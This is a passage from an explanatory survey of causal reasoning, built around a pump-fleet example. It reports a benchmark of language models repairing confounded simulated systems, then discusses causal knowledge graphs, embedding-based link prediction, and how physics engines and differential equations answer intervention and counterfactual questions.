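Here U is the average true output under do(fix), do(no change) or do(best fix). A harmful fix scores zero, and a fix needs at least 0.9 to pass. The model must also explain the cause by naming a signal that marks it, listing the misleading correlates, and stating the direction of each relevant control's effect. Chen and colleagues accept a result only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

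The systems have nine causal structures, each designed so that a fix chosen from correlations without testing will fail. The pump logs are an example of a confounded reversal, where coolant looks harmful but the company needs more of it. The table shows how often three models found a working fix, whether or not they could explain it. The GPT figures are averages of three runs on 54 systems, and the Claude Opus 5.5 figures are from one run on 540 systems.

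| Structure | Difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal looks like a cause because of a confounder | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Selection | The records leave out some units in a misleading way | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Confounded reversal | The helpful direction looks harmful | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Instrument only | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
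| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported output but not the true output | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Dose window | Both too little and too much fail | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Competing causes | Two separate causes each need a fix | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and a second cause needs its own fix | 6% | 0% | 0% |

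On the 54 systems, Chen and colleagues accepted 43% of GPT-6 Astra's results, 32% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 17% of Claude Opus 5.5's, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%. Acceptance rates varied considerably between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's were 43%, 22% and 31%.

Models did much better when Chen and colleagues told them what to find out. In a companion test, models could sample data and run experiments to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% under at least one agent design, while guessing without data gave about 50%. Harder tasks, on which each model had only four turns, included listing every cause of a variable and finding an action that improves one outcome without harming another. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94% on these tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90%, although Gemini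 almost never repaired a failing system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, got no higher than 77% on the harder tasks.

Chen and colleagues also traced how far each repair attempt got. In the next table, a "lever" is a control that acts on the true cause. The figures come from each model's first run, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

| Share of attempts in which the model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
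|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a lever on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 55% |
| Tested the levers in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Ran a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Also explained the cause correctly | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

The two GPT models usually found the right controls but often missed the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 often failed to test the right control, or tested it only in the direction that made things worse. After testing a fix that worked, the models recommended it 95% of the time.

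Models failed nearly every attempt on two kinds of system. In systems with competing causes, they rarely recommended fixes for both causes. Systems with a hidden subtype need a separate policy for each subgroup as well as a fix for a second cause. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right subgroup policy in three attempts, but left out the other fix each time.

A simple script did almost as well as the best model. It takes one batch of records, ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, tests the top three in both directions, and searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. It fixed 51% of the 54 systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. On the full set of 540 systems, it fixed 52.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%. The script works on systems built to defeat correlational fixes because it uses correlation only to decide what to test, then chooses the fix by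 experiment. Unlike the models, it also kept all its data in memory. But it explained causes poorly and fixed none of the systems with competing causes or hidden subtypes.

### Missing causal competence or weak planning?

Chen and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their traces whether a failure came from causal reasoning, statistics or search. But several of their results suggest that poor planning and record-keeping account for much of the problem. When GPT-6 Astra could see its whole history instead of only its notes, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. The same change raised Claude Opus 5.5's fix rate from 39% to 52%. Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate also rose from 17% to 30% when it had 30 experiments instead of 15. The models' causal knowledge did not change in any of these comparisons. However, full history did not help GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Haiku 5.5.

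Other failures look more like gaps in causal reasoning. When the records may be confounded, a model should test a promising control in both directions, as the script does. Claude Opus 5.5 often did not, even though it answered 98% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. It could use the relevant knowledge to answer a question but did not reliably apply it when deciding what to ask. Across all the models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. This matters if conditions change, because a company that knows only that a setting worked cannot tell when it will stop working.

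In systems with two causes, a model may stop after finding the first because it has used up its experiments, or because it never considers that the first cause explains only part of the loss. Repeating the tests on those systems with a larger experiment budget and a prompt to look for a second cause would help distinguish these explanations.

Weak planning seems the better explanation for most of GPT-6 Astra's failures, since the model tested the right controls in the right direction in 89% of attempts. Weak planning does not explain the unsupported claims in the CausalDS exams, where the models only had to recognize that the graph and the data did not determine the effect.

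## What can a knowledge graph say about causes?

A language model trained on pump manuals holds their causal claims somewhere in its weights, where nobody can look them up one by one. A knowledge graph stores such claims as separate entries. Part of the graph for the pump fleet might look like this:

- (pump 17, instance of, centrifugal pump)
- (centrifugal pump, has part, shaft seal)
- (high load, causes, overheating)
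- (coolant, reduces, overheating)
- (overheating, causes, pump failure)

Each entry in a knowledge graph is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. An ontology defines which classes of thing exist, which relations can connect them, and which conclusions follow from the entries. One rule might be that every member of a class has the parts listed for that class. If a shaft seal is listed for pumps, software can deduce that pump 17 has one, although nobody entered that fact.

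A path query finds all chains of triples that fit a pattern. An engineer who asks what leads to pump failure through one or two "causes" links gets overheating and high load. Coolant is missing because its link is "reduces", so she adds a rule:

(X, reduces, Y) and (Y, causes, Z) → (X, reduces, Z)

The software now infers that coolant reduces pump failure. This is the right direction, even though the raw logs show a higher failure rate with coolant (25%) than without it (18%). But the triples contain no rates, so they don't show the size of the effect. Turning coolant on everywhere, instead of off, cuts the failure rate from 30% to 17.5%, but the triples would be the same if it cut the rate only to 29%.

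### Guessing missing links

Large graphs have many gaps. Link prediction fills them with statistical guesses instead of deductions. The usual tool is an embedding, which gives every item a position, written as a list of numbers. As Zellinger, Stephan and Roth (2024) explain in *Counterfactual Reasoning with Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, a formula then scores each possible triple, and the software accepts those that score above a threshold. One of the simplest formulas is TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013:

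score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

Here h and t are the positions of the subject and object, r is a displacement that represents the relation, and the bars mean distance. Training adjusts the positions and displacements until stored triples score close to zero and randomly altered ones score much lower.

Suppose training puts high load at (0, 0), overheating at (2, 1) and pump failure at (4, 2), and represents "causes" as the displacement (2, 1). The two stored triples, "high load causes overheating" and "overheating causes pump failure", then both score zero. The graph has no "causes" triple for clogged filters, but the manuals link them to many of the same parts and repairs as high load. Training therefore puts clogged filters near high load, at (0.1, 0.2).

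| Candidate triple | h + r | t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clogged filter, causes, overheating | (2.1, 1.2) | (2, 1) | −0.22 |
| Clogged filter, causes, pump failure | (2.1, 1.2) | (4, 2) | −2.06 |
| Overheating, causes, high load | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | −4.47 |

With a threshold of −0.5, the software adds only the first triple, which is a sensible guess. But it would also add a triple in which a warning light causes the pump to overheat, which is false, if the manuals linked the light to the same parts and repairs.

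TransE also represents causal chains poorly. If high load causes overheating, overheating causes failure, and high load causes failure, all three triples can score zero only if the displacement equals twice itself, which means it is zero. The score then no longer distinguishes cause from effect. More flexible formulas, such as TuckER's, avoid this problem, but they too learn from patterns in the stored facts.

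### What an arrow means

*Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (Hagen, Allein and Potthast, 2026) gives an example close to the pump fleet. One maintenance report states that motor overheating causes pump failure, and another denies it. A graph of causal claims can keep both statements, each with its source. An analyst building an SCM must choose between them, using further evidence or assumptions.

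| | Causal-claim graph | SCM |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow from overheating to failure | A source states that overheating causes failure | The analyst assumes that overheating may affect failure directly |
| No arrow | No source makes the claim, or the software missed it | The analyst assumes that there is no direct effect |
| Contradictory statements | Both can stay | The analyst must choose |
| Loops | Allowed | Excluded by the standard methods |
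| Size of the effect | Usually absent | Given by the equations, or estimated from data |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. An analyst who used a claim graph as a causal graph would be assuming that any effect the manuals don't mention does not exist.

Claims also lose their context. Hagen and colleagues cite the headline "Study finds peanut consumption in infancy may prevent peanut allergy". Without "in infancy", the claim would be that eating peanuts prevents peanut allergy.

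Extraction errors can also reverse the direction of a causal link. From the title "Ultraslow earthquake indicates deep crustal movement", the software extracted the claim that the earthquake causes the movement. The title only means that scientists can infer the movement from the earthquake. The software could make the same mistake with a maintenance note that vibration indicates a worn bearing.

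### Size and accuracy

Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2020) built CauseNet by collecting 11.6 million causal relations from the web, using software that looks for wording such as "cause" or "due to". They estimated that 83% of the extractions were correct, meaning that the software extracted the claim accurately, not that the claim is true. CauseNet contains the claim that sugar makes people hyperactive and, as Hagen and colleagues point out, the claim that vaccines cause autism.

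Hassanzadeh (2024), in *WikiCausal*, tested CauseNet's coverage against 826 causal relations between events in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph linked to Wikipedia. Of these, 427 connect general classes of event, such as epidemics or tsunamis, and 399 involve at least one particular event, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. After a program had matched CauseNet's phrases to Wikidata's events, CauseNet contained 54 of the 826 relations, or 6.5%. All 54 were among the general relations, of which they make up about 13%. A graph like this might include the claim that overheating damages seals, but it would not include the cause of a particular failure, such as pump 17 breaking on Tuesday.

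The 6.5% probably understates CauseNet's coverage, because the matching program made many mistakes and the articles do not mention every relation in the key. Hassanzadeh therefore recommends using the recall figures to compare methods, not as absolute measures. He also used a small language model to estimate precision, at 86.5% for the full CauseNet and 92.5% for a stricter subset. The model answered questions of the form "Could X result in Y?", which is a generous test because many things could result in many others.

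Most large causal graphs leave out counterclaims, meaning statements that one thing does not cause another. Hagen and colleagues included them when they extracted 198,641 relations from 807,335 post titles on r/science, a Reddit forum about research. Of these relations, 8,564 (4.3%) are counterclaims. For 143 pairs of events, their graph contains both a claim and a counterclaim. In another 99 cases, a general claim conflicts with a more specific one, which may be a legitimate exception. For example, fire causes smoke, but a methane fire may not.

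To find such exceptions, software arranged the events from general to specific, but some of the results are odd. One branch runs from "accident" through "fall" and "falling from the sky" to "a meteor fall". On separate test data, the extraction software scored about 85% to 87% (F1) at recognizing causal text, but only 70% to 73% at marking the exact phrases for cause and effect. Errors in one step can carry over into the next. Even a correctly processed title may omit conditions that the study stated.

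In *Causals*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 369,184 items and 1,272,418 links from news reports. More than half of the links record only that a report mentions something. Just 15,707 of all the links (1.23%) are explicit claims that one event caused another. Many of the others record relationships through which an effect could spread, such as which company supplies which. If a pump company's seal supplier closes its factory, the pump company has a problem only if it lacks spare seals and cannot buy them elsewhere. The graph contains no equations for working this out. Nobody has yet estimated how accurate the graph's claims are.

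### Why chains of true claims can mislead

Suppose one pump manual correctly states that coolant shrinks rubber seals, and another correctly states that shrinkage cracks ceramic seals. An extraction program leaves out the seal materials and stores (coolant, causes, seal shrinkage) and (seal shrinkage, causes, seal cracking). A path query then returns coolant as a cause of seal cracking. But coolant cracks neither kind of seal, because rubber seals shrink without cracking and coolant does not shrink ceramic ones.

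Keeping the context does not prevent every error. High load makes operators use more coolant, and coolant reduces failures. Chaining these two true statements leads to the false conclusion that high load reduces failures. In the logs, the failure rate is 34% at high load and 9% at low load. Nothing confounds load in the original pump graph, so high load raises the failure rate.

The chain describes a real benefit, but it is only one of two routes from load to failure. If operators used coolant in 20% of high-load periods instead of 80%, the failure rate at high load would rise from 34% to 46%. The extra coolant therefore lowers the failure rate by 12 percentage points, while the other route raises it by 37. An SCM can combine the two effects because its equation for failure includes both load and coolant. A path query returns each route separately, without the numbers needed to combine them.

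Longer chains also connect too many things. Lin and colleagues picked 100 starting points in Causals and followed the links outward, leaving out mere mentions. One step reached 13 other items on average, two steps reached 431 and three reached 4,425. A few starting points raised the three-step average by reaching tens of thousands of items, and the median was 1,255. A list of possible consequences that long would be of little use to a company.

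Blübaum and Heindorf (2024), in *Causal Question Answering with Reinforcement Learning*, tested chaining on CauseNet. They asked 173 questions of the form "Does X cause Y?" The correct answer was yes for about half of them. An exhaustive search answered yes whenever it found a path. With paths of up to two links, 94% of its yes answers were right, but with up to three links only 75% were.

The search could also follow links backward from effect to cause, so this drop does not measure how often forward chains fail. Blübaum and Heindorf blame those backward steps for many of the false answers. In the pump graph, a search that went back from coolant to high load and then forward to failure would follow the back-door path from section 2.

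A program trained to choose promising links visited 29 items per question instead of 3,687 when following up to three links, and 93% of its yes answers were right. It found 61% of the true causal pairs. It answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% for GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Unlike GPT-4, it could give a source for every link it used.

### Adding interventions and counterfactuals

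Several researchers have tried to use knowledge graphs to answer questions about actions. Most successful designs get their causal meaning from an SCM or a similar model.

Jaimini and Sheth (2022), in *CausalKG*, attach effect sizes to causal links. The usual web standard for triples, RDF, connects only two items at a time. An extension called RDF* allows a whole triple to be the subject of another, so the pump graph could include:

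((coolant, reduces, pump failure), changes failure rate by, −12.5 points)

The estimate of a causal effect comes from outside the knowledge graph. An expert supplies a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a probability table for each variable. An analyst then uses the network and observational data to estimate the effect. In Jaimini and Sheth's driving example, distraction leads to a sudden lane change and then a collision. Their knowledge graph stores the total effect of distraction on the collision, the part that passes through the lane change, and the part that does not.

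An effect size stored in a knowledge graph can be wrong for another site. At the second pump site in section 2, which runs at high load 90% of the time, coolant lowers the failure rate by 18.5 points instead of the stored 12.5. Someone would need the causal model to calculate the new figure.

In *What If*, Pachera, Palmiotto and colleagues (2024) propose storing the structural causal model itself in a property graph, a database in which both items and links can have properties. Each variable would have its structural equation as a property, and a new query command would solve the equations under do(X = x).

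Pachera and colleagues give a counterfactual example about Ali, who smokes ten cigarettes a day and has moderate lung disease. The database would infer his background factors from those facts, set his smoking to zero and recompute the severity of his disease, the same three steps as for pump 17 in section 2. The causal meaning comes entirely from the equations. Pachera and colleagues present the design as a vision, without experiments.

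Pachera and colleagues' proposal for obtaining the causal graph is weaker. One sample query draws an arrow from smoking to heart disease if it finds a person who smokes and has heart disease. By that rule, one blue pump that failed would produce an arrow from blue paint to failure. They suggest further queries that check the arrows against statistical relationships in the data, but these checks cannot determine which variable is the cause.

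*Csql* (Mahadevan, 2026) turns documents into database tables of causal claims. A language model expands each document into many small causal diagrams, and the database scores each claim by how often it recurs and how plausible the diagrams seem. From one newspaper article about the origins of upright walking, the system produced 501 concepts and 65 causal links. The top-scoring link, from walking upright to metabolic efficiency, appeared in 15 diagrams. These scores measure support within the generated text, not the size of an effect. The diagrams are also not independent evidence, because a language model generated them all from the same article.

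*Csql* also has a "do-cut" operation, which deletes all the links out of a concept. This is almost the opposite of do(X = x) in an SCM, which removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it because those carry the effect. A do-cut on coolant would delete the link from coolant to overheating. The engineer would see which claims start from coolant, but not what happens when somebody turns the coolant on.

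*From Document Layout to Causal Topology* (2026) has the same problem. It describes its changes to a graph as equivalent to the do-operator, but one of them deletes a node's outgoing links.

In *Lifted Causal Inference in Relational Domains*, Luttermann, Hartwig and colleagues (2024) start from a full probability model with directed links and define an intervention in the standard way. They contribute a faster algorithm for cases where many objects behave alike. Ten identical pumps have 1,024 possible combinations of failing and surviving, but only 11 possible numbers of failures. If only the number matters, the algorithm can treat the pumps as a group. When the company orders coolant for pump 17 alone, the algorithm separates that pump and keeps the rest together.

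Luttermann and colleagues tested this on a model of employees and training programs, with up to 4,096 employees. Computing time grew exponentially for methods that handled each employee separately, but not for theirs. Someone must supply all the probabilities, and the method loses its advantage when individuals differ, for example if every pump has its own history of wear.

*Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) also takes its definition of a counterfactual from SCMs and applies it to ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with probabilities.

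Without using a causal model, Zellinger and colleagues add a hypothetical triple to a graph, such as (Elvis Presley, citizen of, Denmark), and retrain the embedding until that triple passes the threshold. They then check which other triples now pass. A correct system should accept that Elvis speaks Danish and still accept unrelated facts.

The answer key came from rules that a program mined from the graph, such as inferring a person's language from their country. People who judged 306 of the rules' conclusions agreed with only 58.2% of them. On the cases with human labels, the best embedding classified 35% of the changed facts correctly after retraining, up from 8% before. GPT-3.5 reached 54% but also rejected many facts that should have stayed the same.

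The method also cannot distinguish observing a fact from intervening to make it true. Adding the triple (pump 17, has setting, coolant on) could raise the score of (pump 17, runs at, high load), because the two often occur together in the fleet's records. Raising the score would be a mistake if somebody had just ordered the coolant turned on.

### What graphs do well

A knowledge graph's main advantage is that people can inspect and correct it one entry at a time. If an engineer doubts that overheating causes seal failure, she can look up the manual or report behind the claim. In Causals, 92% of the explicit causal claims link to at least one source record, although the public version leaves out the articles. If a manufacturer withdraws a manual, the engineer can delete its claims without retraining anything. Pachera and colleagues suggest using database triggers to recheck a causal link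 whenever the data behind it change.

Knowledge graphs also cover far more subjects than any one team of experts could. This makes them useful before anyone has built an SCM, when the main problem is knowing which variables to consider. An engineer can query the graph for everything that has a causal link to both coolant use and pump failure. The results might include high load, which she already knew about, and hot weather, which she had not thought to record. She can then look for these candidate confounders in the logs. Even a graph with millions of claims leaves out most causes, so an empty result would not rule out confounders. Researchers can also use the graph's causal claims to narrow a search for the causal graph or to supply a language model with sources.

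## How does a physics engine answer what-if questions?

A physics engine calculates how hot a seal will get and how soon, whereas an engineer can learn from a knowledge graph only that coolant reduces overheating. The engine starts from a description of the pump at one moment, uses equations to work out how fast each quantity is changing, moves forward by a short time step, and repeats the calculation.

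One equation is enough to show this for the seal of a pump at high load. Friction heats the seal, and heat escapes to surroundings at 20 degrees Celsius:

C dT/dt = P − k(T − 20)

T is the seal's temperature and dT/dt is how fast it changes. P is the heating power, 2,000 watts. C is the heat needed to warm the seal and the metal around it by one degree, 50,000 joules. k is how many watts escape for each degree the seal is hotter than its surroundings, 25 without coolant and 50 with it.

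Suppose the pump starts at 20 degrees without coolant and the program takes 100-second steps. In the first step no heat escapes, so all 200,000 joules from friction go into warming the pump, which raises its temperature by 4 degrees, to 24. In the second step, 25 × 4 = 100 watts escape, and the remaining 1,900 watts raise the temperature by 3.8 degrees, to 27.8. Each step adds less than the one before, until at 100 degrees heat escapes as fast as friction supplies it. With coolant, the temperature levels off at 60 degrees.

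The exact solution after 200 seconds is 27.6 degrees. The program overshoots slightly because it treats the rate of heat loss as constant within each step. Shorter steps reduce this error but take more computing time. Steps that are far too long give meaningless results. With 5,000-second steps, the program would predict 220 degrees and then −80.

### Moving parts that touch

Most physics engines simulate moving objects, so the state consists of the position and velocity of every part. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, describe the loop that most modern robot simulators use. In each time step, the program does the following:

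1. Add up the forces that do not come from contact, such as gravity and motors.
2. Find which objects touch or overlap.
3. Compute the contact forces that keep objects from passing through one another.
4. Update the velocities from the total force, and then the positions from the new velocities.

For a single object of mass m, the fourth step is v_new = v + (F/m)Δt and x_new = x + v_new Δt, where F is the total force and Δt is the time step.

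The third step is the hardest. Touching objects can push each other but not pull, and the force disappears when they separate. Friction is at most the friction coefficient, μ, times the force pressing the objects together. A one-kilogram wrench presses on the pump housing with about 10 newtons, so if μ is 0.4, friction can resist up to 4 newtons. A sideways push of 3 newtons doesn't move the wrench, but a push of 6 newtons leaves 2 newtons to accelerate it, so it slides one meter in the first second. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) tests engines on simple cases like this one, which have exact answers.

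When many objects touch, each contact force depends on the others, and contacts switch abruptly between sticking, sliding and separating. Engines use different approximations to keep the calculation fast. MuJoCo, which is popular in robotics research, lets objects overlap a little and pushes them apart over several steps. PhysX, Nvidia's engine, separates them within one step. Bullet stops after a fixed number of attempts to find the forces, even if the result does not quite satisfy the contact laws.

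### Interventions and reruns

To simulate an intervention, an engineer changes a parameter or a state and leaves the other equations alone. Turning the coolant on changes the parameter k from 25 to 50. Spraying the seal with cold water until it reaches 40 degrees changes the state T, but the temperature then climbs back toward 100. Holding the seal at 40 degrees throughout replaces the temperature equation with a fixed value, as do(T = 40) does in an SCM.

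To answer a counterfactual question, the engineer resets the simulation to the state before the failure, changes one thing and runs it again. Suppose pump 17's seal was at 20 degrees when Tuesday's run began, and seals fail at 90 degrees. The simulated seal reaches 90 degrees after about 69 minutes without coolant, but never gets above 60 with it. The simulator's answer to the insurer's question is therefore that the pump would certainly have survived with coolant, whereas perfect experiments could only place the probability between 40% and 100% (section 2). The extra certainty comes from the equations, which contain no randomness, so the outcome is fixed once the starting temperature is known.

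That answer is wrong if pump 17 failed because of wear, which the equations omit. A worn bearing that happened to break after 69 minutes would have broken with coolant too. The model predicts no failures in high-load periods with coolant, but 30% of those periods in the fleet's logs ended in failure, so the equations do leave something out.

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran simulated robot tests to find out whether the robots or the simulator caused failures. In one test, a robot places a can in a basket. The physics engine, PhysX, sometimes reported an overlap of about two centimeters between the can and the basket wall when the two were not touching. It then removed the whole overlap in one step. In one case this threw the can out at 22 meters per second, which the test counted as the robot's failure.

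Zhou and colleagues replayed these attempts with the same motor commands but limited how fast PhysX could push the can away. One robot-control model had failed 23 of 90 attempts, and 21 of those failures included such an ejection. When rerun this way, 18 of the 21 succeeded. The cause was a fixed threshold in the collision calculation. With a smaller threshold, the model succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before.

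PhysX cannot restore a saved state exactly once objects touch, and restored runs drifted by millimeters to centimeters, so Zhou and colleagues replayed every attempt from the beginning. The replays kept the robot's original commands, although the robot might have moved differently if the can had stayed in the basket. Similarly, rerunning pump 17's Tuesday with coolant on means assuming that the operator would not have responded by running the pump harder.

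Simulators can also check what-if answers from other kinds of model. Yu and Ha (2026), in *From Explanations to Interventions*, used a program to search for changes to a patient's treatment that would make a prediction model forecast survival. They tried six of these changes in Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, and the simulated patient survived in five cases.

### From differential equations to structural causal models

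*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) showed when an SCM can be derived from equations like the pump's. The system must settle into a single resting state wherever it starts, and must still do so when some of the variables are held fixed. The analyst sets every rate of change to zero, which for the pump gives 0 = P − k(T − 20), and solves for T to get the structural equation T ← 20 + P/k.

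The same resting equation could also be rearranged to k = P/(T − 20), as if the temperature determined the coolant. The differential equation rules out that reading because it describes the rate of change of T. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each resting equation with the variable whose rate of change the original differential equation describes. An intervention on a variable replaces the equation labeled with that variable.

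This method can produce SCMs with loops. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a row of weights connected by springs between two walls, with friction to bring them to rest. If the springs are identical, each weight comes to rest midway between its neighbors, so neighboring weights affect each other. Unlike the thermostat in section 2, this system still has exactly one resting state when somebody holds a weight in place.

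The SCM loses information about timing. In the simulation, an uncooled pump at high load reaches 87 degrees after one hour, so a one-hour run stays below the limit of 90 and is safe. An engineer who had only T ← 20 + P/k would expect every such pump to fail, because the equation gives only the temperature at which the pump settles, 100 degrees. The method gives no SCM for systems that never settle, such as a standard predator-prey model in which the two populations rise and fall forever.

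Mooij and colleagues left open what to do when the resting state depends on the starting state. Suppose a pipe connects two identical coolant tanks, one holding 30 liters and the other 10. The levels even out at 20 liters each. If somebody holds either tank at a fixed level, the other settles at that level, so the structural equations for the two levels have to be A ← B and B ← A. But any two equal levels satisfy these equations, so they don't determine that the tanks settle at 20 liters.

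Blom, Bongers and Mooij proved in *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) that a common chemical reaction has this problem. An enzyme binds to a substance, turns it into a product and is then free again, so the total amount of enzyme stays the same. No SCM whose variables are the four concentrations can fully describe how the resting state responds to interventions and starting amounts. Blom and colleagues proposed causal constraints models, which add rules such as "the total stays constant" and list the interventions under which each rule still holds. For the tanks, the rule no longer holds when somebody fixes a level, because that requires adding or removing coolant. These models had no intuitive causal graph when they were introduced.

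Some physical laws have no causal direction. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, discusses the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure, volume, amount and temperature. Which variable is the effect depends on the experiment. Kalinin proposes storing such a law without arrows and requiring each intervention to specify which variable the experimenter sets and which one responds. Pearl had objected to a similar proposal, arguing that analysts should look for more detailed equations that do have a direction. Kalinin accepts this and identifies these as the differential equations that describe how the system settles. He also describes newer work that extends SCMs to changing and randomly disturbed systems, including a version of do-calculus for them.

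### Finding the starting state and the parameters

A rerun is only as good as the engineer's knowledge of the original conditions, and she usually has to infer these from incomplete readings. Suppose pump 17 failed after 16 minutes instead of 69. The original model cannot be right, because the simulated seal is then only at about 50 degrees. Two corrections would explain the failure:

| | Worn seal | Hot start |
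|---|---|---|
| Temperature at the start | 20 degrees | 84 degrees |
| Temperature at which the seal fails | 50 degrees | 90 degrees |
| Without coolant | Fails after 16 minutes | Fails after 16 minutes |
| With coolant | Fails after 23 minutes | Cools toward 60 degrees and survives |

The insurer's answer depends on which explanation is true. One temperature reading from the start of the run would settle it.

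Parameters cause a similar problem. Without coolant, a second pump with twice the heating power, heat capacity and heat loss would have exactly the same temperatures as the first. If coolant then removes an extra 25 watts per degree from each, the first pump settles at 60 degrees and the second at 73. The temperature logs without coolant therefore fit both sets of parameters but do not determine what coolant would do. This is the identification problem from section 2, and physical equations do not remove it. In *A Survey on Machine Learning Approaches for Modelling Intuitive Physics*, Duan, Dasgupta and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in working out both the mass and the friction of objects from videos of collisions.

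Fitting parameters can also hide errors in the equations. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, used recordings of 550 tosses of a ten-centimeter acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They adjusted the friction, stiffness and damping in three engines to match the recordings as closely as possible:

| | Average position error (share of cube width) | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
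|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 0.22 |

Acosta and colleagues measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting the surface. They suggest that the engines may need different values to compensate for effects that their contact models leave out. An engineer predicting the effect of oiling the table should therefore not treat the fitted values as properties of the table.

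### When small differences grow

Errors in the pump's starting temperature shrink over time. Two uncooled pumps that start 10 degrees apart are less than 4 degrees apart after 33 minutes, and both end up at 100 degrees. In a chaotic system, small differences grow instead. If an error doubles every second, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a reliable forecast by only ten seconds. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives atmospheric turbulence as an example of behavior that nobody could reproduce exactly, even with a perfect model.

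Mechanical systems can also be very sensitive to small changes. Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, gave language models puzzles in a simulated two-dimensional world, including one with a catapult. Changing the drop height by 0.25 units moved the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units. The notes from one series of experiments also include a warning about a "chaotic zone", where steadily increasing a setting did not move the landing point steadily in one direction.

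A single counterfactual rerun is hard to interpret when the system is chaotic. If turning the coolant on changes the outcome, but so does a tiny shift in the starting position, the rerun does not show that the coolant made the difference. The engineer has to run many simulations from slightly different starting positions, with and without coolant, and compare how often the pump fails.

### How closely engines match real objects

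In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared simulations from three engines with motion-capture recordings of real objects in 14 kinds of experiment. They gave the engines the objects' measured physical properties and left the other settings at their defaults. The table shows five of the experiments. A value of 1 means the simulation was as far from the average real result as a typical real trial was.

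| | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal block sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal block on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Soft foam being twisted | 17.14 | 10.86 | 16.78 |
| Satin cloth being flung | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |

The engines generally simulated sliding accurately, but not impacts, foam or fast-moving cloth. In simulations of Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls that transfers an impact from one end to the other, two engines transferred only 20% and 26% as much momentum as the real device, and the third produced no valid result. Simulated pendulums that should have kept all their energy gained or lost up to 4% of it. Tuning the engines might reduce some of these errors. *GAUGE* does not cover fluids, so its results do not show how well an engine would simulate coolant flowing around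 a seal.

The choice of engine can decide the answer to a question such as whether a robot keeps hold of an object while shaking it. In *GS-Playground* (2026), which introduces a new engine, the robot kept hold in all 90 trials with the new engine's CPU version, in 60 with Genesis, and in at most 4 with three versions of MuJoCo. The new engine's developers designed this test, so it may favor their approach, but the engines' results clearly differ.

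Physics engines are often better at predicting how well a robot will do overall than at reproducing its exact motions. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested robots on matching real and simulated tasks, such as sorting objects and handling towels and clothing. Across 22 pairings of a robot with a task, the real and simulated scores correlated at 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. For 14 of the pairings, they also fitted the simulator's parameters to measurements, which reduced the average difference by 20%. Because these scores are averages over repeated attempts, they do not show whether the simulator would correctly predict how one particular attempt would have gone under other conditions, which is what the insurer wants to know.

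### Missing equations and computing time

Aljalbout and colleagues list effects that simulators often leave out, including wear, temperature changes and the drop in a battery's voltage under load. They add that simulators usually represent people as simple agents with fixed movements and reactions. The pump's heat equation doesn't include operators, so it cannot explain why the logs show more failures with coolant on. To explain that, an engineer would need a rule for when operators use coolant, which physics does not supply.

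Even when the equations are known, solving them can take too long. The pump simulation needs only about 40 steps to reach 90 degrees, but simulating the coolant's flow would require dividing the space around the seal into small cells. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by eight and usually requires shorter time steps. The basic calculation for rigid robots is fast. Le Lidec and colleagues report that a computer can work out the contact-free acceleration of a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom in a few microseconds. But training a robot by trial and error can take billions of simulation steps. Neural simulators (section 8) are one attempt to reduce the computing time.

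### Do people have a physics engine in their heads?

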